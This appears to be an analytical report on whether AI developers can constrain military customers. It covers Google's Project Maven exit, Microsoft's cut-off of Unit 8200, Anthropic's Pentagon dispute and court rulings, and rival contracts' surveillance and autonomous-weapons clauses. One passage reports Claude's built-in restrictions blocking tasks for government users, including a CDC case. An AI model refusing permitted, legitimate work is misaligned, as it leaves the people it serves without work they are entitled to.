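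Sullivan eventually reached a similar conclusion. By 1984, he had endorsed a bill that would turn much of his voluntary code into law, with fines of up to $1 million, according to *For U.S. Firms in South Africa, The Threat of Coercive Sullivan Principles*, a Heritage Foundation paper that opposed the bill. In 1985, he gave South Africa two years to end apartheid. When the deadline passed in 1987, he called on American companies to leave.

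Scholars still disagree about the code. Webb reports that Sethi and Williams judge it fairly positively and that Larson thinks it was bound to fail from the start because of flaws in its wording. Webb thinks that it created some pressure for reform and that Black workers made good use of it, but that it did little to threaten the most violent parts of apartheid. Seidman sees it mainly as a warning about voluntary codes, since companies accepted even modest duties only after years of organised pressure.

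Part of this disagreement comes from conflating investors' pressure on companies with companies' pressure on the South African state. Investors got signatures, spending and some promotions from companies. Companies got much less from the state, and few of them tried hard. Calling the code a success for engagement is therefore ambiguous unless it's clear which relationship is meant. Withdrawal also had drawbacks. The head of the monitoring office described a local managing director who had just raised his company's grade from the lowest to the highest when the American parent sold the company. The new owners told him to stop running it as a charity.

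### Objections to borrowing from finance

Even with these cases, there are good reasons to doubt that we can learn much about military suppliers from research on investors. One reason is that the research describes averages across many companies, whereas a single official's temperament may decide a dispute between one developer and one government. The percentages therefore can't be carried over. The claim that a threat is weaker when the party making it is easy to replace holds up better, because it applies to individual bargains too, but the finance research can't show how large the effect will be in a particular dispute.

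Militaries also don't pursue profit. A company can compare the cost of a reform with the cost of losing investors, but officials may object on principle to any restriction from a supplier. The bargaining example can include this by adding the value officials place on their independence to the cost of the restriction. If that value is 30, even a restriction with no practical cost exceeds the limit of 25. Outsiders can't observe that value, so the example is more useful for showing whether a change raises or lowers leverage than for predicting who will win.

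A supplier may know more than its customer about what the product can safely do, an advantage that shareholders usually lack. *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* argues that some uses are beyond what current technology can do "safely and reliably". If a model often misidentifies targets, a ban on using it to select them without human review may benefit the military. The military may reasonably suspect that a supplier is exaggerating the danger of a use it dislikes. Even so, a supplier's request for a restriction based on reliability probably has a better chance of success than investors' requests that threaten a company's main business, which have a poor record.

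Replacing a supplier can also do more damage than replacing an investor, because AI models differ in quality, whereas a share is the same whoever owns it. Suppose a developer withdraws a model that makes one serious error in 100 uses, and the military replaces it with one that makes two. If the military uses the new model just as often, the withdrawal doubles the number of serious errors. A worse model might make commanders more cautious, but the developer would need to know a good deal about the customer to rely on that.

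Finally, the finance studies follow companies over years, while AI models can overtake one another in months. A coal company's relationship with its bank changes slowly enough that a loan refused in 2015 can affect a power plant in 2020. A developer with a clear lead today may have only a slight one when its contract comes up for renewal. The comparison is still useful, but a developer should expect to lose its leverage sooner than a lender would.

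### Should a supplier constrain an elected government's forces?

Some critics think developers should not seek this leverage at all. The Washington Times (2026) published an argument that Anthropic's position undermines civilian control of the military. Private industry has long supplied the US armed forces with new technology such as radar, jet engines and GPS, and none of it "came with corporate veto power over military use". Contractors do not answer to voters, unlike the elected leaders and appointees who are responsible for the use of force. Microsoft's board took a similar view when it opposed the 2022 shareholder proposals on military sales.

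People can share this objection even if they oppose what the government wants to do or how it treats suppliers. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic’s Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* calls the designation of Anthropic an abuse of power and finds the prospect of AI surveillance by the Trump administration harrowing. It also accepts that Anthropic has a legal right to set terms for its services. But it argues that a company that attaches policy conditions to defence contracts is making a decision that belongs to almost 350 million Americans and their representatives.

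In his statement, Amodei accepts that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He says that Anthropic has never objected to particular operations, and that the two uses in dispute, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, were never part of its contracts. A company that declines to sell something is not governing how an army fights, because the government can buy it from someone else. Similarly, most people would not say that an engineer who refuses to design weapons has usurped Congress's authority.

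This reply is stronger when the military has more substitutes. When a rival's model is nearly as good, one company's refusal leaves the military worse off by 5 in the example, which is hard to see as a veto. When every capable supplier makes the same demand, the military may have to give up either the forbidden use or the technology. A joint refusal would therefore give developers the most leverage but also expose them most to the democratic objection. A developer can't consistently tell critics that its refusal constrains nobody while telling its staff that it will stop the use.

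Most South Africans could not vote for the apartheid government, so a company that supplied its police and army could defy it without overriding the choice of the country's people. An American company that refuses to supply the American military can't rely on that precedent and needs a different justification, such as a wish to avoid complicity, doubts about reliability, or the lack of a law covering the use.

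Several writers think the remedy is legislation. Schneier on Security's *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026) argues that if the public finds mass surveillance or autonomous warfare unacceptable, it should pass laws against them. If people dislike how the government pressures suppliers, they should also strengthen the legal protections around procurement. Tech Policy Press's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* argues that the Pentagon should keep final authority over lawful use, but that safeguards within the models have a role as an extra defence against errors, misuse and unintended escalation.

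A law forbidding a particular use would also solve the developer's bargaining problem, because no rival could win the contract by offering that use. The American ban on computer sales to South Africa's police and military worked this way, at least among American suppliers. But Congress might not act, or might expressly permit a use that a developer considers wrong. If Congress permitted the use, the developer could no longer argue that it was filling a gap in the law, though it could still refuse to take part.

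## What happened when AI developers refused military uses?

Google in 2018, Microsoft in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026 each refused a military customer something it wanted. All three customers could turn to other suppliers, and there is no public evidence that any of them gave up the use the developer objected to. Refusing did little harm to Google and Microsoft. In response to Anthropic's refusal, the US government tried to cut the company off from every defence contractor, and the two sides were still in court in November 2026.

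### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because the armed forces were recording far more drone video than analysts could watch. The project trained software to pick out vehicles, buildings and people in the video. Google joined that year as a subcontractor, which became public when Gizmodo reported it in March 2018. Google said its software flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses only.

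More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to leave the project and promise never to build warfare technology. About a dozen resigned. The contract was worth about $9 million at first, but leaked emails suggested it might grow to $250 million a year. On 1 June, the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract. The following week, the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. Google said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

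The protest worked roughly as Chang and Hong's theory predicts, since Google needed skilled engineers and some of them cared what they worked on. It had much less effect on the Pentagon. Google kept working until the contract expired in March 2019, so the Pentagon had nine months to prepare. Other companies, including the start-up Clarifai, were already working on Maven. By the end of 2019, Palantir had reportedly taken over Google's part, and Forbes later reported that Microsoft and Amazon had won Maven contracts together worth about $50 million. The change of suppliers may have delayed the project, but there is no public estimate of how long.

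The US military later used Maven in the way the protesters had feared. In February 2024, a US Central Command official told Bloomberg that Maven's software had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. The ceiling on Palantir's contract for the system rose from $480 million in 2024 to about $1.3 billion in 2025. These sums don't measure what Google gave up, because the later system does much more than label video.

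If the Pentagon changed its conduct, the best evidence is the five ethical principles for AI that it adopted in February 2020. An advisory board began work on them in the months after the protest, which may have encouraged the effort. But the principles did not rule out using AI to find targets, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the armed forces follow them.

Google probably lost some business for a few years because of its refusal. In October 2018, it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some required security certifications, so it might have lost anyway. The Pentagon later cancelled that contract, and in December 2022 Google won a share of the $9 billion replacement. The government did not formally punish Google for its refusal.

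Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, explained the new principles by citing global competition in AI and argued that democracies should lead. By then, the staff who opposed military work had lost much of their power. In April 2024, Google had fired about 50 workers after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

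### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft enforced its existing terms of service, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians. In August 2025, The Guardian and two Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Sources in the unit said the recordings had helped the military choose bombing targets in Gaza.

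Microsoft had already said in May that a review of its work for the Israeli military had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but it admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. Like Polaroid in South Africa, it learned from journalists what a customer was doing. After The Guardian's report, Microsoft examined its own business records, not the customer's data, and found support for parts of the story, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands. On 25 September, it announced that it had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

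The unit had started to replace Microsoft before Microsoft refused it any services. The Guardian found that within days of its first report, the unit had moved as much as 8,000 terabytes of data out of the Netherlands. The newspaper's sources said the unit planned to use the cloud of Amazon, which already supplied the Israeli government. Microsoft's seven-week investigation gave the unit time to leave, although a company that cut off customers because of one newspaper article would sometimes punish innocent ones. Storage is also one of the easiest services to replace. Less is known about how the unit replaced the AI services, which could have been harder.

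An Israeli security official said Microsoft's cut-off had not damaged the military's capabilities. The official had a reason to play down the loss, but there is no sign that the surveillance stopped. Israel's defence ministry remained a Microsoft customer, and the company said its decision did not affect its cybersecurity work in the country.

Microsoft did not report any significant loss of business. Israel accounts for a small part of its sales and has no legal power over the company comparable to the US government's. The episode is a fairly good example of a supplier enforcing its terms against an army in wartime while keeping the rest of the relationship, though it does little to show that a supplier can change what an army does.

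### Anthropic's two restrictions

Anthropic's refusal is much better documented than the other two, because the company sued. The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military work were looser than its commercial ones and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but they forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

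The Pentagon had accepted these terms for some time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous killing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough to kill autonomously. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

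The Pentagon held that the law, not a supplier, should limit what the armed forces do. One of Anthropic's concessions seems to have strengthened that objection. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said that in a meeting on 4 December 2025 the company offered exceptions to its restrictions, but the Pentagon would have to call for permission when it needed one. Anthropic presumably meant to be flexible, but a commander could see the offer as a company asking to approve operations.

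The dispute worsened after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. Media reports linked the episode to the US capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the government acted against the company that Anthropic did not object to the use.

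On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He said the Pentagon had many other suppliers, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Anthropic publicly refused on the 26th. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it, even on work unrelated to defence.

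The talks continued anyway. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

### Two designations, two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. One is a procurement law known as section 3252, and the other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The laws define a supply-chain risk differently, so one designation could be unlawful and the other lawful.

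| | Section 3252 | 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | A list that includes sabotage but also "manipulate" |
| Which court decided | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Anthropic won on 27 August | The Pentagon won 2–1 on 25 September |

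Lin issued an injunction on 26 March that suspended the first designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors, but did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the second designation while it considered the case, so contractors still could not use Claude on defence contracts, as MeriTalk explained. The judges weighed a fairly limited financial risk to one company against the danger of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

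In August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that an honest disagreement over contract terms did not make Anthropic a saboteur. The government's case had changed during the lawsuit. In March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. After the company showed that it could not reach or alter a model once the military was running it, the government argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Government lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

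Some of Lin's strongest evidence came from the government's behaviour. Like Amodei, she thought Hegseth's threat to force Anthropic to supply the Pentagon contradicted the claim that the company was a danger. Michael prepared the memo justifying the designation one business day after Hegseth announced it. Officials had also nearly finished a contract with Anthropic, which is hard to explain if they believed it might sabotage them. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier, but not that it could use these penalties against one it had rejected.

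In the D.C. Circuit, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, took a broader view of risk and held that the 2018 act does not require a bad motive. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority opinion as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains each new version of Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the majority considered this a way of manipulating the product that could deny the military its use. Anthropic argued that it had no remote switch, but this did not settle the matter because the Pentagon would need new versions.

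The majority also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). One known case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin treated that case as minor because the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

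The majority's argument reflects a reasonable concern, since commanders need to know that a model will work, and nobody can fully predict what a newly trained model will refuse to do. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier's power to attach conditions to critical technology can endanger operations even if the supplier doesn't intend sabotage. But every AI developer trains its models to refuse some things. If that is enough to make a supplier a risk, the law lets the Pentagon act against any AI developer, and it can choose to act only against those that won't sign.

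Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made a similar point in dissent. She thought "manipulate" should cover only subversive and deceptive acts, as the other terms in the list do, and not a contractor's open enforcement of its own restrictions. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, so the courts do not contradict each other on the two statutes, but they disagree about free speech. Lin found that the government acted largely because of what Anthropic had said in public, while the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon acted because the company refused a contract term. If Lin is right, the Constitution also protects other developers from punishment for arguing their case publicly. On the D.C. Circuit's account, a developer that refuses a term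 without saying anything publicly could still receive the same designation.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are little evidence for a forecast, and Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing.

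Anthropic had many more allies in court than the government did. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs from former military leaders, 149 former judges, technology trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in their personal capacities. Investors usually press companies over their military customers, but some supported Anthropic in resisting one. Investor Advocates for Social Justice, which publicised the campaign at Palantir, also joined a brief.

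### How long did it take to replace Claude?

The Pentagon's removal of Claude is the best public evidence of how hard it is for a military to switch AI suppliers. The Pentagon had reason to move fast, because it was fighting a war and its leaders had declared Anthropic a danger. In early March, its chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by about the start of September.

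By June, the move was about two-thirds complete. The Pentagon was then testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Generals had also been calling smaller companies, as Stone (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved. He said the Maven work, in which Palantir's software had used Claude, had moved months earlier, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

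In early October, a little over seven months after Trump's order, the Pentagon declared that it had stopped using Anthropic's tools. BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported the announcement, although some of the BBC's sources disputed that the move was complete. Even by the official account, the Pentagon missed its own deadline by several weeks. The last third of the work took roughly as long as the first two-thirds, probably because the Pentagon changed the easiest systems first.

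Seven months is far longer than the seconds it takes to replace a shareholder, but short compared with the life of a weapons programme. The estimate is also for one customer under unusual conditions. An army with less money or fewer approved suppliers might take longer, while one that had prepared to switch could be much faster. The Pentagon is now preparing. Michael called its reliance on a single model a mistake and said that getting several was his first priority. If he succeeds, the next developer to refuse will be easier to replace than Anthropic was.

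The time taken doesn't show how good the replacements were, and neither of two officials' remarks is a fair comparison of the models. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than either, but he had led the dispute with Anthropic and would have found it hard to say otherwise. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government platform, which didn't allow users to build AI agents or connect the models to their email.

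Anthropic also offered to help with the handover, which made it easier to replace and gave up some of its leverage from switching costs. It may have thought that abruptly withdrawing a tool from soldiers during a war would be wrong or would confirm the Pentagon's fears. It had little choice in any case, because Hegseth demanded that it keep supplying Claude for up to six months and Trump threatened criminal consequences if it did not cooperate.

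The refusal's effect on military conduct is harder to establish. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon has used any company's model for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous killing since February 2026, or that it would have used Claude for either. Rivals signed their own contracts, and the details of how the armed forces use those models are mostly secret.

The government's policy towards suppliers became stricter. In June, a presidential memo required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the armed forces depend on, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). The dispute may have prompted the memo, but Hegseth's January order against usage restrictions came before Anthropic's final refusal, so the policy was already moving in that direction.

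### What the refusal cost Anthropic

The Pentagon contract, worth at most $100 million a year, was a small part of what Anthropic stood to lose. The company told Lin's court that if all the government's measures took effect, it could lose half or more of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and its total revenue for 2026 could fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Most of the threatened loss came from Hegseth's order to contractors, which would have affected companies that used Claude for work unrelated to the military.

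Some of the damage was immediate. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that by September, Anthropic was saying the designation had cost it billions in lost business. A high figure would have helped the company's legal case, and no one outside the company has published an estimate.

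The court's injunction probably spared Anthropic much greater harm. It lifted the ban on contractors' ordinary commercial dealings with the company after less than a month. Government lawyers later argued that Anthropic had not suffered serious harm, since its valuation had risen and agencies had not ended their contracts. Judge Lin replied that this was because she had stopped the measures. A developer without the money for a long lawsuit, or in a country whose courts defer more to the government, might have fared worse.

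Anthropic may have gained customers too. Claude topped Apple's US chart of free apps just after the designation, although people who download a free app bring in little money compared with large businesses. Investors bought about $79 billion of new shares when the company went public in November, even though they knew the D.C. Circuit had upheld one of the two designations. They evidently thought the company could prosper without the Pentagon, but that doesn't show whether the dispute raised or lowered Anthropic's value.

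The government also kept working with Anthropic on a product it particularly wanted, even while the Pentagon was telling a court that the company could not be trusted. In April, Anthropic introduced Mythos, a new model that it offered for defensive cybersecurity. Amodei discussed possible collaboration on Mythos with senior White House officials on 17 April. News reports cited in Lin's order said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using the model.

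## What have AI developers gained by staying and negotiating?

The Pentagon demanded that AI developers let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, but OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted. OpenAI got the most in return. By its own account, it kept control of its safety filters, placed its staff alongside military users and won a contract term against surveillance of Americans. Google reportedly settled for a statement of what the military should not do. There is no public evidence that any of these terms changed how the armed forces use AI.

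### OpenAI's agreement

In July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office gave Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements with the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's (CDAO, 2025). On 27 February 2026, the day of Anthropic's deadline, OpenAI signed an amendment that put its models on classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, lists three uses the company rules out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

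The contract clauses in the same statement are narrower than that list. They allow "all lawful purposes" and forbid the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, pointed out in a letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which leaves officials to decide what is appropriate.

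OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies of February 2026, even if the government later weakens them. The published clauses only partly support this. The sentence about testing autonomous systems gives a date for Directive 3000.09, but the one about human control does not. Other parts of the contract may fill the gap.

The original surveillance clause in OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon mostly listed existing laws. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that customers boycotted ChatGPT, at least one senior employee resigned, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal. On 2 March, OpenAI announced new wording, which says the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The Pentagon agreed that this covers tracking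 people with personal data bought from companies.

The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services under this contract. Altman said serving them would require "a follow-on modification" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

OpenAI got better terms from the Pentagon within days of signing, although suppliers would normally expect their best chance to come before they sign. The Pentagon had particular reason to compromise that week because it had just banned one of its two approved suppliers of AI for classified work.

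The published clauses don't name anyone to settle disputes about whether a use is lawful. Pentagon lawyers will presumably decide first. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, but a lawful use would not break them, even if OpenAI found it objectionable.

OpenAI relies more on technical safeguards. It keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the filters and other software that check what a model is asked to do and how it responds. It also supplies its models only through the cloud, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. That argument works well for a drone that has lost its radio link, but a model in the cloud could still choose targets for a weapon that stays connected. The Pentagon may also have given up little by accepting cloud-only access, since a Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that current language models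 are too large and slow to run on a drone.

Control of the filters is probably OpenAI's most valuable term, because a filter can block a request without any official's cooperation. But that control may not be secure, because the presidential memo of June 2026 requires suppliers to get approval before modifying a model that the armed forces depend on, and officials could argue that a stricter filter is a modification.

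### What the contract records show

The Intercept, a news site, sued the Pentagon under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of contract records, which confirm one of OpenAI's claims. The 27 February amendment provides for OpenAI engineers to work within the military, including at combatant commands (the headquarters that run operations) (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). The engineers' stated job is to help the military use the system, which is different from policing its use.

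The amendment also has a "System Oversight" section, but the government blacked out all of its text, so outsiders can't tell who oversees what. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section. This is weak evidence of a difference, because the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks.

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (The Intercept, 2026) describes another document, which conflicts with OpenAI's public account. Under this document, OpenAI would deliver "Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates" for national security work. OpenAI says that the document was the Pentagon's draft, that OpenAI rejected the phrase and that the signed contract does not contain it.

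The evidence is mixed on whether the document The Intercept received was the final contract. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and nothing marked this one as a draft. A separate paper, signed on 6 February, records OpenAI's agreement to a version of the contract with the same number. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, and later said it was not the final version. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase appears in no "active" contract with OpenAI, which leaves open whether an earlier one included it.

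OpenAI's account is plausible, because a draft and a final version could easily share a number. If that account is right, removing the phrase is one of the clearest gains any developer has made by negotiating, because the clause would have obliged OpenAI to weaken its model's refusals. The government promised to release the correct document but gave no date. The 27 February amendment has a section with the same heading as the disputed one, but that section's text is blacked out too.

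### Google's and xAI's terms

Google signed its agreement for classified work in April 2026. Its terms are less certain than OpenAI's because Google has never confirmed them and the reported wording comes from one anonymous source, as The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* points out. That source spoke to the technology news site The Information. A source, possibly the same one, also confirmed to Axios that the deal allows "all lawful use" (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026).

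Google's reported contract with the Pentagon says the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons unless humans properly oversee and control it, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, thinks this wording means such uses would be unwelcome but would not breach the contract, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. The same article reports that Google has no right to "control or veto" lawful military decisions and must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. OpenAI says it kept control of its own filters.

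xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reached its agreement in February, a few days before Anthropic's deadline. It accepted "all lawful use", and no limits on that use are public.

| | OpenAI | Google (reported) | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose | All lawful uses |
| Surveillance of Americans | Forbidden if intentional | "Should not" happen without human oversight | No public limit |
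| Autonomous weapons | Forbidden where law or policy requires human control | "Should not" happen without human oversight | No public limit |
| Who controls the safety filters | OpenAI | Google, which must adjust them on request | Not public |
| Can the developer end the deal? | Yes, if the Pentagon breaks the terms | Not public | Not public |

OpenAI also tried to negotiate for its rivals. It asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms and to settle with Anthropic, and it opposed designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Hegseth signed the designation four days after OpenAI's deal. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for work on classified networks. Warren asked whether all eight had the same terms, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of them wording it had refused to give Anthropic. If the reports about Google are accurate, either the Pentagon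 did not offer Google the terms OpenAI got, or Google did not insist on them.

### Did the Pentagon give up any use?

The Pentagon seems to have agreed more readily to restate existing law and policy than to accept new limits, much as companies agree more readily to disclose information to investors than to change their practices. The clause on autonomous weapons requires human control only where the Pentagon already has to provide it. Google's clause is only a statement, if Bullock reads it correctly.

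OpenAI's March amendment is the best candidate for a real concession. Legal experts told Nolan that American agencies can lawfully buy personal data from brokers and have AI analyse it, which could amount to mass surveillance. The amendment appears to go beyond existing law by forbidding this. However, it applies only to "deliberate" tracking and opens with "consistent with applicable laws". The government could argue that it may still analyse Americans' data it collected while pursuing someone else.

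The Pentagon might have refrained from this surveillance anyway. OpenAI says that officials considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and did not plan to use its models for it. If so, the amendment has not yet changed anything, although it could matter under later officials. But the Pentagon's refusal to accept Anthropic's ban suggests that it valued keeping the option at least somewhat. It may have accepted OpenAI's amendment because it found the wording less restrictive, or because it needed a supplier more urgently by then.

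Nobody outside the government and OpenAI can check whether the military obeys the amendment. Even with the full contract, outsiders would need records of how the military used the models, and that use is classified. The contracts are also hard to find, because the Pentagon buys much of its AI through "other transaction agreements", which, as Poulson explains, are exempt from disclosure on the government's public spending website. OpenAI's cleared staff may know more, but they could not freely publish what they saw.

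### Pressure inside Google

Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, spent early 2026 trying to stop Google's deal with the Pentagon. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), he explains that he did not rely on a mass petition because he thought Google would hardly care if 100 engineers left. He thought it could not easily lose Jeff Dean, its chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini models, who had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

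Turner gathered about 250 signatures on a petition asking Dean to act. He also wrote a 25-page counteroffer with contract language and a plan for a seven-member review body appointed by the chief scientist. The body could delay a deal by up to ten days but not block it. If executives overruled the body, Google's AI staff would learn of it in an annual report.

Dean publicly signed a court brief supporting Anthropic but did not take up Turner's suggestion that he head the review body. Demis Hassabis, who then ran DeepMind, referred the proposal to senior policy staff. According to Turner's shorter account in Transformer, junior staff looked at it, but the senior staff never answered him. Managers had assured Turner that Google would not accept an "all lawful use" deal. Google signed one anyway, after more than 600 employees had asked its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified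 work. Turner then resigned.

His campaign may have caused some delay. The New York Times, which Turner quotes, reported in March that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because of Project Maven and the brief, and feared that it might back out again. But their reluctance produced no visible concession. Turner infers from the weak contract that Dean never threatened to resign, but Dean could have made the threat and failed. Dean left in August, though no public evidence connects his departure to the Pentagon. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, describes wider trouble at DeepMind, where Hassabis stepped down as chief executive at the same time.

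Google's managers defend the decision. An internal memo said that the company "proudly" works with the US military. Hassabis argued that Google needs to work with democratic governments, and told staff that the company's AI principles had not changed, because it still weighs benefits against harms. Turner replies that Google used to promise in advance not to build weapons, but now decides case by case. Hassabis also doubted that a governance board would do the right thing under pressure, and preferred to have responsible people take part in decisions. Turner objects that those people face the same pressure, with less transparency, and that Hassabis's own participation produced no binding limit.

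At least three others have resigned over Google's military work this year. René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android, announced his departure in June, saying that management had lost its moral compass (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, left in October and told the BBC that Google seemed to know little about how the Pentagon was deploying its models. A Google spokesperson replied that the company uses a consistent process to review public-sector contracts and protects staff who raise concerns. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the BBC's report, includes both statements.

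Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had worked on electricity grids at DeepMind, also resigned in October. She had stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026).

Google's staff had much less influence than they had over Maven in 2018. Laura Nolan, who resigned from the company over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened workers and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists they once used to organise. Managers could also point out that competitors had signed similar terms, and that refusing might bring a penalty like Anthropic's, whereas in 2018 Google had risked little more than losing a contract.

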